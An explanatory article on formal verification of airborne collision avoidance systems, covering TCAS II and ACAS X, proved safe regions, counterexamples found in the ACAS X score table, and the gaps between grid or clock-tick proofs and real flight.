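# What formal verification of airborne collision avoidance reveals about gaps between proofs and deployed controllers

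## What does an airborne collision avoidance system do, and what is verified about it?

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, tells the pilot how to avoid it. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when assigned altitudes and controllers' instructions have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require these systems on large airliners, and most of the world followed. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that jet transports now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times less often than in 1970, an improvement credited partly to collision avoidance.

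Collision avoidance is a narrow task and its failure is easy to define, which has made these systems a favourite subject for formal verification researchers. A proof can cover every encounter that a mathematical model allows, not just those someone has simulated. But the proof holds for the pilots, sensors and computers in the model, which differ from the real ones.

### One encounter, from detection to response

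The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder. The system acts mostly in the last minute before a possible collision. TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which today's airliners carry, sends a radio interrogation every five seconds, or every second when the threat is greater. The intruder's transponder, a radio that answers interrogations automatically, replies with an identity and an altitude. TCAS II calculates the distance from the delay of the reply and estimates the direction, much less reliably, from the strength and phase of the signal. Newer equipment also uses ADS-B, a periodic broadcast in which an aircraft reports its own position from satellite navigation.

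If the track points to a close pass, the pilots first get a traffic advisory, which only helps them look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". Verification papers deal almost entirely with these instructions and call them advisories, including "clear of conflict", which means no instruction. Pilots train to obey a resolution advisory immediately, according to Wagner (2026) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a briefing for the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The advisory takes priority over instructions from air traffic control. When both aircraft carry a system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", and the other must pick a compatible advisory.

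An airborne collision avoidance system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. These limits define a flat cylinder around the ownship that the intruder must not enter. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision. The definition ignores the shapes of the aircraft, so a simulator or a proof can treat each one as a point.

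### TCAS II: rules written by hand

TCAS II first projects both aircraft's flight paths in straight lines at their present speeds. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance both fall below set thresholds, the system alerts. It then picks an advisory in two steps.

The software first chooses a direction. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react followed by constant vertical acceleration, and picks the one that leaves more vertical separation. It then chooses the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet and the chosen direction is down. The candidates are to limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or descend at 2,500. The software tells the pilot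 to descend at 1,500 because that is the mildest advisory that gives at least 400 feet.

Many further rules supplement this core, covering poor tracks, strengthening or reversing an earlier advisory, and several intruders at once. To limit nuisance alerts near the ground, the system issues no resolution advisories below 1,100 feet when climbing or 900 feet when descending. With so many rules, changing one can affect both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to foresee. As traffic grew denser, TCAS II alerted too often, and engineers found it difficult to fix. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a redesign since 2009, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. The result is the ACAS X family.

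### ACAS X: a table computed by optimization

ACAS X replaces the rules with a very large table of numbers. The designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty defined by the possible states, the available actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include any relevant history.

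In the vertical version, a state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. This time, usually written τ, summarizes the whole horizontal geometry in a single number. The actions are the advisories. An NMAC carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. The transition probabilities account for random acceleration by the intruder and variation in the pilot's reaction time.

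Dynamic programming then turns this description into scores. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation, known as the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ<sub>s′</sub> T(s′ | s, a) · max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of issuing advisory a in state s, and all scores start at zero. R(s, a) is the immediate reward. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The maximum over a′ is the score of the best advisory available in s′, and the sum weights it by the probability of reaching s′. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards slightly so that the scores converge. The computer works backwards from the moment when horizontal separation is gone, so it scores each state after the states that can follow it.

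Suppose, with invented numbers, that an NMAC carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01, that there is no discount, and that the aircraft are one step from passing each other. If the probability of an NMAC is 0.25 with no alert and 0.05 with a climb advisory, staying silent scores −0.25 and the climb −0.06, so the system alerts. If the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.035, the scores are −0.04 and −0.045, so the system stays silent although a climb would be marginally safer. It also stays silent if an NMAC is certain either way, because the scores are −1 and −1.01. Katz and colleagues show the same feature in the real tables: the policy has a notch right in front of a collision, where the best action is no advisory because none would help. "Optimal" here means best on average for a chosen set of penalties, not that every entry avoids every avoidable NMAC.

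A computer can store scores only for a finite grid of states, whose points engineers call cutpoints. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examined a development version whose score table combined two sub-tables, with about 700,000 and 38 million points. In flight the true state nearly always lies between cutpoints, so the software interpolates. The state is also uncertain, so the tracker supplies a set of weighted estimates and the software averages the scores over them. Finally, the software applies "online costs" for factors the optimization left out, such as nearness to the ground or coordination with another equipped aircraft, and issues the advisory with the best score.

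### Why anyone proposed neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns, which requires more variables: range, bearing, relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. Its tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes as too large for older avionics. The proposed replacement was 45 small neural networks totaling about 3 megabytes. Each network approximates the part of the tables for one of five previous advisories and one of nine intervals of the time until vertical separation is lost.

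Julian and Kochenderfer compressed a table of their own from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes by training neural networks to imitate it, and the networks chose the table's advisory 94.9 per cent of the time. The remaining disagreements may be harmless if they lie along boundaries where two advisories are about equally good, but a few may not be. Simulation cannot rule out harmful disagreements because it samples finitely many encounters from a continuous space, so the compressed tables became one of the first test cases for verifying neural networks.

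### What flies in 2026, and what the papers study

TCAS II is in service on at least 25,000 aircraft, according to an April 2025 EUROCONTROL count. The current version is 7.1, but some older versions remain legal in the United States.

Nearly all the standards and rules for ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, are in place. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write avionics standards, published its standard in 2018 and revised it in 2023. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added it to the international rules in November 2022, and the European Commission (2025) now lets airliners carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. But Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA briefing, reported that the agency had certified no ACAS Xa units and received no applications. EUROCONTROL could not say in 2025 when the first equipped aircraft would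 fly in Europe. The Air Current, a trade publication, wrote after the NTSB's January 2026 report on a collision near Washington that the FAA had "yet to certify any commercial version". The NTSB (2026) then asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft and retrofits on existing ones, but in June AIN (2026), another trade publication, still described such a mandate as only possible. On this evidence, ACAS Xa has flown in tests, including a nine-month evaluation across the United States, but does not protect airline passengers today.

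The drone versions are at an earlier stage of adoption. The standard for ACAS Xu dates from December 2020, and the one for small drones, ACAS sXu, from December 2022. Neither was approved for European airspace in April 2025.

The literature uses "ACAS X" loosely for several different things, and a result about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

| Object | What produces the advisory | Relation to real aircraft |
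|---|---|---|
| TCAS II version 7.1 | Hand-written rules | In airline service |
| Development versions of ACAS X | Score table plus online costs | Forerunners of the published standards |
| ACAS Xu prototype networks | 45 networks that imitate an early ACAS Xu table | Research benchmark |
| VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS | Tables and networks that researchers built from scratch | Open-source imitations of early ACAS Xa and Xu |

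Jeannin and colleagues worked with the ACAS X development team on "run 13" of ACAS Xa, three years before the standard appeared, so their findings apply to an industrial system but not necessarily to the table in the final standard. Clavière and colleagues call the ACAS Xu networks a "real-world use case", which somewhat overstates their realism. The networks imitate an early table and can only advise turns, while the standardized ACAS Xu also issues vertical advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer describe VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS as notional systems, which they wrote because parts of the real family were not public.

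### The vocabulary of proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. The usual alternative is to simulate random encounters and count the NMACs, but this takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. If the probability of failure is one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of runs.

A verification tool is sound if it never reports an unsafe system as safe, and complete if it can prove every true property. Safety depends on soundness. An incomplete tool may just fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

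An open-loop property concerns a single output of the controller for a range of inputs, for instance that a network always advises a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left. It does not cover how the aircraft move over time. Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties "only sanity checks". Closed-loop safety means that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs as the controller and aircraft act on each other over time. Each advisory changes the flight path, and the new position leads to a new advisory, until the aircraft have passed.

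Researchers usually prove closed-loop safety with reachability analysis, which tracks whole sets of states rather than the single state a simulation tracks. For example, if VerticalCAS advises an ownship in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the model lets the pilot accelerate upwards at between 8.33 and 16.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the ownship is 4.2 to 8.1 feet higher and climbing at 8.3 to 16.2 feet per second. The analysis finds every advisory the controller could issue anywhere in that set of states, moves the set forward another second under each advisory, and repeats. If none of the sets includes an NMAC, no NMAC can happen in the model.

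Exact sets soon become unmanageable, so tools replace them with larger, simpler sets that contain them, a method called over-approximation. For example, if a tool stores height and climb rate as two separate ranges, its set includes an ownship that has gained 8.1 feet but climbs at only 8.3 feet per second, which no constant acceleration could produce. These extra states do not invalidate a safety proof, because if the larger set contains no NMAC, neither does the exact one. But if the tool finds an NMAC, it may be in one of the extra states. Proving the model unsafe requires a counterexample, which is a concrete state or flight path that violates the property.

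### Six links between a proof and an aircraft

A proof about a collision avoidance system applies to an aircraft in flight only if the specification, the model of motion, the model of human behavior, the sensor data, the discretization and the code are all adequate.

The specification defines what counts as failure, but it cannot require that an NMAC never happen. Jeannin and colleagues point out that no advisory will save two aircraft that are already head-on at the same altitude and too close to manoeuvre. Any provable claim therefore has to be conditional on where the encounter starts. They computed safe regions, the geometries from which following a given advisory provably avoids an NMAC, and compared the score table with them.

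The proofs rest on assumptions about how aircraft move and how pilots respond. In the model of Jeannin and colleagues, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and never reacts, and the ownship changes only its vertical speed. The pilot begins to comply within five seconds, with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. When an advisory strengthens an earlier one, those limits become three seconds and a third of the acceleration of gravity. Clavière and colleagues put both aircraft at the same altitude, with fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and let the ownship enter a turn instantaneously. These assumptions are reasonable, since most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But the first model excludes a pilot who takes six seconds to respond, so its theorem doesn't cover that flight.

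Proofs often leave out sensor error. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the ownship has exact information about the geometry, but real transponders report altitude in rounded steps, and errors in real bearing estimates persist from one reading to the next. Discretization also leaves gaps in space and time. Checking every cutpoint does not cover the interpolated scores in between, and checking every second does not cover the flight between seconds. Clavière and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for this gap in time.

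Finally, manufacturers implement the logic in their own units, working from standards that give it as pseudocode for TCAS II and as Julia code for ACAS X. The ACAS X code uses online costs as well as the table. Jeannin and colleagues left those costs out of their comparison, so an advisory they found safe in the table could still change before the pilot heard it.

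## What did the comparison of ACAS X with proved safe regions find?

Jeannin and colleagues proved which advisories are safe in which situations, then checked the run 13 score table of ACAS Xa against the result. At about 15 billion of the table's 649 billion cutpoints, or 2.3 per cent, the table's advisory did not meet the proved safety condition, although another advisory would have. Through one of these cases, the developers found an error in how the table estimates time, and they started to correct it. But most of the 15 billion seem to be situations that a later advisory could still resolve, so 2.3 per cent is not ACAS X's failure rate.

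Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017), whose group had been the independent verification team for ACAS X since 2013, had no official definition of safety to work from. They report in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* that the system had no precise requirements, only the informal goal of improving on TCAS in both safety and alerting. They took the absence of an NMAC as their criterion. The table was too large to verify directly, so they proved a formula for the safe regions and compared the table with it point by point.

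### From a flight path to a safe region

Suppose an ownship is descending at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute) when its pilot gets the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" and reacts at once. In the model, an obedient pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second. After that the pilot keeps climbing at least that fast. A pilot who does only the minimum flies a parabola followed by a straight line, which Jeannin and colleagues call the nominal trajectory. Its height after t seconds is

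h<sub>n</sub>(t) = ½a<sub>lo</sub>t² + vt, while t < (v<sub>lo</sub> − v)/a<sub>lo</sub>

h<sub>n</sub>(t) = v<sub>lo</sub>t − (v<sub>lo</sub> − v)²/2a<sub>lo</sub>, from then on

Here v is the initial vertical speed, v<sub>lo</sub> is the lowest vertical speed the advisory allows, and a<sub>lo</sub> is the minimum acceleration. Heights and vertical speeds are relative to the intruder. In the example, the intruder flies level while the ownship sinks 39 feet, is back at its starting height after 6.2 seconds, and then climbs steadily.

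An obedient pilot may be above this path but never below it. The intruder is therefore safe if it is more than 100 feet below the nominal trajectory whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally:

for every t ≥ 0: |r − r<sub>v</sub>t| > r<sub>p</sub> or h − h<sub>n</sub>(t) < −h<sub>p</sub>

In this condition, r is the present range, r<sub>v</sub> is the closing speed, and h is the intruder's height above the ownship. The NMAC definition sets r<sub>p</sub> at 500 feet horizontally and h<sub>p</sub> at 100 feet vertically. If the intruder is 10,000 feet ahead and closing at 500 feet per second, it comes within 500 feet after 19 seconds. By then even the minimum climb has taken the ownship up 320 feet, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is now less than 220 feet above the ownship. An intruder at any greater height is outside the safe region, because the pilot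 may climb faster than the advisory requires.

A condition about every t is slow to check billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore traced by hand the lower edge of the area that the NMAC cylinder sweeps out along the nominal trajectory. The edge has a few pieces, each with its own inequality and no "for every t". For a distant intruder and a climb advisory, the inequality is

h < (v<sub>lo</sub>/r<sub>v</sub>)(r − r<sub>p</sub>) − (v<sub>lo</sub> − v)²/2a<sub>lo</sub> − h<sub>p</sub>

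which gives the same 220 feet in the example. Descent advisories have mirror-image formulas.

### The theorem, line by line

The formula for the safe region comes from a drawing of one particular path, while real pilots can follow infinitely many. Jeannin and colleagues proved that it covers them all, using differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its statements have the form p → [α]q, which means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every possible run of the program α. Slightly shortened, the theorem for a pilot who reacts at once is:

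```
1  init ∧ Safe(r, h, v, w, v_lo)  →
2  [ ( ( ?true ∪ (w := −1 ∪ w := +1); v_lo := ∗; ?Safe(r, h, v, w, v_lo) );
3      a := ∗;
4      { r′ = −r_v,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a  &  w·v ≥ w·v_lo  ∨  w·a ≥ a_lo }
5  )∗ ]  ( |r| > r_p  ∨  |h| > h_p )
```

Line 1 is the precondition. *Init* stands for simple facts, such as a non-negative closing speed, and *Safe* is the safe-region formula for the advisory in force. An advisory consists of a vertical speed v_lo and a direction w. The direction is +1 if the pilot must stay at or above that speed, as in "climb", and −1 if the pilot must stay at or below it, as in "do not climb". If the encounter starts outside the safe region, the theorem does not apply.

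In line 2, the system acts. The sign ∪ means that either side can happen. On the left, the test ?true always succeeds, so the system keeps its current advisory. On the right, the system picks either direction and any speed, but the test ?Safe then discards every run in which the new advisory is not safe from the current position.

In line 3 the pilot chooses any vertical acceleration, and in line 4 the aircraft move. The range shrinks at the closing speed, the height difference changes with the vertical speed, and the vertical speed changes with the acceleration. The model describes an obedient pilot only through the condition after the & sign. Throughout the motion, the aircraft must either already have the vertical speed that the advisory requires or be accelerating towards it at a_lo or more.

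The star in line 5 repeats lines 2 to 4 any number of times, so the pilot can vary the acceleration and the system can change the advisory. The last bracket states that the intruder is outside the NMAC cylinder. The motion in line 4 can stop after any length of time, so a statement about the end of every run also covers every moment during the run, as Prebet and Platzer (2026) explain in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*.

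This theorem does not refer to the score table. It applies to any system that issues advisories only within their safe regions, so the proof still holds when the table changes. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) draws on the theorem to check neural networks. But because the theorem leaves out the table, it proves nothing about ACAS X by itself.

The team checked the proof by computer, using the theorem prover KeYmaera in 2015 and its successor KeYmaera X for a longer journal version. In the journal version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) report that most of the work went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables until the Mathematica software could solve it. They first tried to prove the explicit inequalities safe directly, but found it much easier to prove the "for every t"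 condition safe and then prove that the two formulations are equivalent.

Prebet and Platzer report that transferring the safety proof from one version to the other still took more than 200 proof commands, which they cut to 16 with a new method. This reduction may matter more for the next system than for this one, since engineers change a design many times and have to repeat the proofs.

### Angled approaches, slow pilots and silence

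The theorem above describes a head-on encounter in a single vertical plane. Most aircraft approach each other at an angle, but Jeannin and colleagues showed that this makes little difference as long as neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed.

Seen from the ownship, the intruder then moves along a straight horizontal line. Its position is given by the distance s still to go along that line and the constant sideways offset n by which the line misses the ownship. Since r² = s² + n², the aircraft are within 500 feet exactly when s² ≤ r<sub>p</sub>² − n². If the offset is more than 500 feet, there can be no NMAC. Otherwise the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a narrower cylinder, of radius √(r<sub>p</sub>² − n²). For example, if the intruder's path misses the ownship by 300 feet, the equivalent cylinder has a radius of 400 feet. The team proved this step in KeYmaera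 as well.

Another version of the theorem allows for a pilot who reacts late and meanwhile accelerates the wrong way, at up to a third of the acceleration of gravity. If an ownship is in level flight and its pilot begins to comply with a climb advisory after three seconds, then in the worst case the aircraft is by that time 48 feet lower and descending at 32 feet per second. It sinks another 64 feet before it starts to climb, which puts it about 113 feet below its original altitude seven seconds after the advisory.

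The same version of the theorem covers "clear of conflict", when the system gives no advisory. This counts as safe if the system would still have a safe advisory to give after waiting one more second while the pilot accelerates up or down within the same limit.

All of these results assume exact position data, a pilot who complies in time, and a single intruder that flies straight and has no collision avoidance system of its own. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later let the intruder manoeuvre.

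### Checking 648 billion points

The run 13 table has 648,591,384,375 cutpoints, one for every combination of 101 ranges, 187 closing speeds, 37 approach angles, 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 33 states of the previous advisory. At each one, the team looked up the advisory with the best score and tested it against the explicit inequalities. They left out the online costs and an advisory for encounters with several intruders.

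Each cutpoint falls into one of three groups. It is safe if the table's advisory meets the proved condition. It is a counterexample if the table's advisory does not meet the condition but another available advisory would. It is unresolvable if no available advisory would meet the condition.

With a three-second pilot delay, Jeannin and colleagues found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent. The remaining 97.7 per cent were "safe or unresolvable". With an immediate response, they found 15,639,730,729 counterexamples, or 2.4 per cent.

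Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had already tried the method on a smaller scale in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They examined 4,461,600 head-on states in run 12, the previous version of the table, assuming an immediate response. The table's advisory failed in 44,306 of them, about 1 per cent. In 11,524 of those, the aircraft were too close for any advisory to work, and in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been safe.

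### A "do not climb" advisory that causes an NMAC

In the most serious kind of counterexample, the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had issued no advisory. Jeannin and colleagues describe one in which two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at a closing speed of 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet above the ownship and descending at 50 feet per second, while the ownship is climbing at 50 feet per second. The table's advisory is "do not climb", and the pilot obeys at once.

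Levelling off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity takes 6.2 seconds, during which the ownship gains another 155 feet. It then stays at that height while the intruder descends to it. The following table gives heights in feet above the ownship's starting altitude.

| Time (seconds) | Horizontal distance (feet) | Intruder | Ownship with no advisory | Ownship after "do not climb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
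| 0 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.0 | 1,840 | 600 | 600 | 155 |
| 19.4 | 500 | 228 | 972 | 155 |
| 22.2 | 0 | 89 | 1,111 | 155 |
| 25.0 | 500 | −50 | 1,250 | 155 |

With no advisory, the aircraft cross in altitude after 12 seconds, while they are 1,840 feet apart horizontally, and the ownship later passes about 1,020 feet above the intruder. With the advisory, they are in an NMAC by 19.4 seconds, when the vertical gap is 73 feet. The vertical gap is 66 feet when they are closest horizontally, after 22.2 seconds.

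The explicit inequalities detect this. In this geometry, "do not climb" is safe only if the intruder starts more than about 1,505 feet above the ownship, while "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" is safe if the intruder starts less than about 1,358 feet above. At 1,200 feet, the system could have ruled out an NMAC in the model by advising the pilot to keep climbing at half the current rate or more.

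After inspecting the table, the team attributed the advisory mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing. Those estimates come from the smaller of the two sub-tables, which has one entry for each combination of range, closing speed and angle. The larger one is used to score the advisories. The timing of the encounter is consistent with this explanation. "Do not climb" keeps the ownship more than 100 feet below the intruder for the first 18.9 seconds, but the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally from 19.4 to 25 seconds. It would have been good advice if they had passed each other a little sooner. When the paper appeared in 2015, the developers were already improving the timing estimates.

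Finding this fault may not have required a proof. The 2016 paper describes a very similar case, with the intruder 600 feet above, and says the ACAS X developers had independently found the same behaviour through simulation. But Kouskoulas and colleagues write that the analysis found hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions in early versions that standard simulation and testing had missed. Both accounts can be true, because simulating a few bad encounters can reveal a type of fault, while the comparison maps every cutpoint where it occurs. However, a count of cutpoints doesn't show how many distinct faults the simulations had missed, and the claim about hundreds of millions of missed conditions comes from the verification team itself.

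### What 2.3 per cent measures

The percentage counts grid points, which the designers spaced more closely where the danger is greater, rather than by how often aircraft are in each situation. For instance, 21 of the 101 ranges are 1,000 feet or less, although aircraft spend very little time that close together. The grid also includes extreme cases, such as a published counterexample in which the ownship climbs at 10,000 feet per minute and the closing speed is 2,350 feet per second, or about 1,390 knots. In a typical encounter, as the 2016 paper describes it, vertical speeds stay within 5,000 feet per minute and closing speeds within 1,000 knots. Estimating collision risk from the counterexamples would require weighting each one by how often it occurs in real traffic.

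The denominator is also doubtful. Jeannin and colleagues repeated the comparison for the journal version. With a three-second delay and the same limit on the pilot's acceleration, they found 14.95 billion counterexamples, almost the same number as before. They state that this check covered only the cutpoints at which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", about 196 billion, which makes the share 7.6 per cent. The 2015 paper describes its check as covering the whole table, but its count is so similar that the same restriction may have applied.

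The 97.7 per cent includes the unresolvable points, so it is not a safety score either. The journal version separately counts 11.6 billion of these points under the same assumptions, or 5.9 per cent of the 196 billion cutpoints. It would be unfair to treat them as errors in the table, since the aircraft are already in an NMAC at some of them, but nobody has proved them safe. Subtracting both these points and the counterexamples leaves about 86 per cent of all cutpoints where the table's advisory is provably safe on its own.

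Other features of the method exaggerate the problem. The proved condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so an advisory can fail it and still be harmless. The 2016 paper describes two aircraft flying apart, with the intruder well above the ownship and exactly 500 feet away. The formula rejects a climb, although only infinite acceleration could produce an NMAC.

A larger distortion comes from the requirement that each advisory be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. In another 2015 counterexample, an intruder descending at 50 feet per second is 1,000 feet above an ownship in level flight. It is only 150 feet away horizontally, and the closing speed is 20 feet per second. The table gives no advisory. In the worst case, the ownship climbs for one second, then gets an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and the intruder still enters the edge of the NMAC cylinder.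 An immediate descent would have avoided the NMAC. But the NMAC happens more than 31 seconds after the start, and the system can issue a new advisory every second. If it strengthened the descent to 2,500 feet per minute after ten seconds, the aircraft would stay roughly 400 feet apart even with a three-second delay.

### Advisories that can be corrected later

When ACAS X engineers saw the first results, they objected that the system often starts with silence or a mild advisory such as "do not climb", so as not to disturb the pilots, and gives a stronger one only if the danger grows. The team tested many of the counterexamples in the full system, and later advisories resolved many of those tested.

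In response, Jeannin and colleagues introduce a weaker condition in their 2016 paper. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe, or if a later advisory can still make it safe. To test a climb advisory, they calculate the lowest and highest paths the ownship could take while the pilot follows the advisory for a limited time. This requires an upper limit on how hard the pilot climbs, which the original model did not need. They then apply the strongest available climb from the end of the lowest path, and the strongest available descent from the end of the highest path. If either maneuver would keep the ownship clear of the intruder, the original advisory is safeable.

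The team checked the run 13 table against this condition using 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. The check took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. The number of counterexamples fell sharply.

| Table and condition | Pilot delay | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12, head-on states only, advisory safe on its own | None | 32,782 |
| Run 13, advisory safe on its own (2015) | None | 15.6 billion |
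| Run 13, advisory safe on its own (2015) | 3 seconds | 15.2 billion |
| Run 13, advisory safeable (2016) | 0 to 5 seconds | 32 million to 899 million |

Depending on the assumptions, the weaker condition produces between 17 and about 470 times fewer counterexamples. Those that remain are more worrying because no later advisory can keep the aircraft safely apart. In one of them, the intruder is 1,500 feet away and 300 feet above the ownship. Both aircraft are descending, the intruder at 3,000 feet per minute and the ownship at 2,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The pilot begins to comply after five seconds and can begin to follow a second advisory after seven. By then, it is too late to reverse into a climb. The strongest descent available is 2,500 feet per minute, which is slower than the intruder's, so the vertical gap shrinks to about 75 feet before the aircraft have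 passed each other. If the first advisory had been "do not descend" or a climb, a later one could have kept them apart.

The number of remaining counterexamples depends heavily on how the pilot is assumed to fly during the delay. With a five-second delay, it is 32 million if the pilot barely changes vertical speed and 899 million if the pilot may accelerate at half the acceleration of gravity. The second assumption may be unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges. The test also fixes the follow-up advisory at the start, although the real system would choose it based on what the pilot had done. Some of these counterexamples may therefore be false alarms too.

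The safeable theorem also has a weakness. In the original model, the system can always keep its present advisory. In the new model, it must find another safeable advisory when the time limit expires. If there were none, the model would stop, and a stopped run counts as having no NMAC. The authors expect that a safeable advisory always exists, but they had not proved it. Even if one does exist, safety in a real flight also depends on the table selecting it when the time limit expires.

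Jeannin and colleagues turned the safeable counterexamples into short test encounters and gave them to the ACAS X designers. They call the comparison a "(thorough) test of the ACAS X logic tables, but not a verification", because it covers only the cutpoints and not the interpolated scores.

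## Does a proof on a grid or a clock tick cover the flight in between?

A proof that covers only grid cutpoints, or checks a second apart, needs a separate argument for what happens in between, and several published analyses don't have one. Calculations of collision probability also depend on the grid. In one study, a coarse grid nearly doubled the estimated risk.

### Between the cutpoints

In flight, ACAS X scores each advisory by multilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the scores at the corners of the surrounding grid cell, with nearer corners counting for more. It then picks the advisory with the best average, which may not be the best advisory at any corner.

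Take a cell with two dimensions, the intruder's relative height and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The scores are invented.

| Intruder's height | Time left | Climb | Descend | No advisory | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 feet below | 10 s | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.20 | Climb |
| 100 feet below | 15 s | −0.06 | −0.30 | −0.12 | Climb |
| 100 feet above | 10 s | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.20 | Descend |
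| 100 feet above | 15 s | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | Descend |
| Level (centre of cell) | 12.5 s | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 | No advisory |

At the centre, each corner has a weight of one quarter. Climbing and descending each score well in one half of the cell and very badly in the other, so both have poor averages. Silence is second best at every corner but has the best score whenever the intruder is within 50 feet of the ownship's altitude, including at the centre. That region is half of this cell, and checking only the corners would miss it. If silence is most dangerous when the aircraft are level, the interpolated score of −0.16 does not reflect that either, because the table has no entry there.

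The real table is finer than this where it matters most. In run 13, the cutpoints for relative height are 50 feet apart within 400 feet of the ownship's altitude and up to 4,000 feet apart at the edges. But Jeannin and colleagues sketch a cell that shows the same effect, and in 2015 they proposed a way to check whole cells.

Their safe-region formula holds at any point, on or off the grid, so the hard part is working out which advisories the software could issue inside a cell. If one advisory is best at every corner, it is best throughout the cell, and they consider it enough to check the corners. Otherwise, they check whether any advisory is unsafe somewhere in the cell and also best somewhere in it. If so, they flag the cell; if not, the cell is safe. A flag may be a false alarm, because the advisory may be unsafe in one part of the cell and best in another. They then sample points inside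 the flagged cell, or cut it into smaller cells and repeat the check. In the example above, a cut at level altitude would create new corners where silence is best, which would immediately reveal the problem.

Determining whether an advisory can score best anywhere in a cell is hard because interpolated scores contain products of the coordinates. Jeannin and colleagues replace the question with a series of convex optimization problems, which are much easier to solve but allow some combinations of scores that cannot occur. If an advisory cannot score best even with these extra combinations, it cannot score best in the cell. They described this as a first attempt, and the 2016 journal version, which counts 29,212,664 interpolation regions in the table, still leaves guarantees for interpolated values to future work.

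### Between the clock ticks

ACAS X updates its advisory once a second, so checking the separation once a second is convenient. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this for the ACAS Xu prototype networks. It lets each aircraft fly at up to 1,200 feet per second, so two aircraft approaching head-on can get 2,400 feet closer between checks.

The NMAC zone is 1,000 feet across, so at that speed the intruder crosses it in 1,000/2,400 = 0.42 seconds. If the intruder is 1,200 feet ahead at one check, it is 1,200 feet behind at the next. Neither check detects an NMAC, although the aircraft were in the same place half a second after the first check. Checks that fall at random moments relative to the encounter miss 58 per cent of such passes.

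Checks once a second are sure to catch a head-on pass only if the closing speed is below 1,000 feet per second, or about 590 knots. Two airliners cruising toward each other close much faster than that. If the intruder's path misses the ownship by 400 feet, it crosses only 600 feet of the zone, and the limit falls to about 355 knots.

This error can make the analysis miss a collision but not report a false one, so it does not weaken Bak and Tran's main finding that the networks allow collisions. They also proved that a modified controller is safe if the ownship's speed stays within a narrower range, but that proof covers only the instants they checked. They note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

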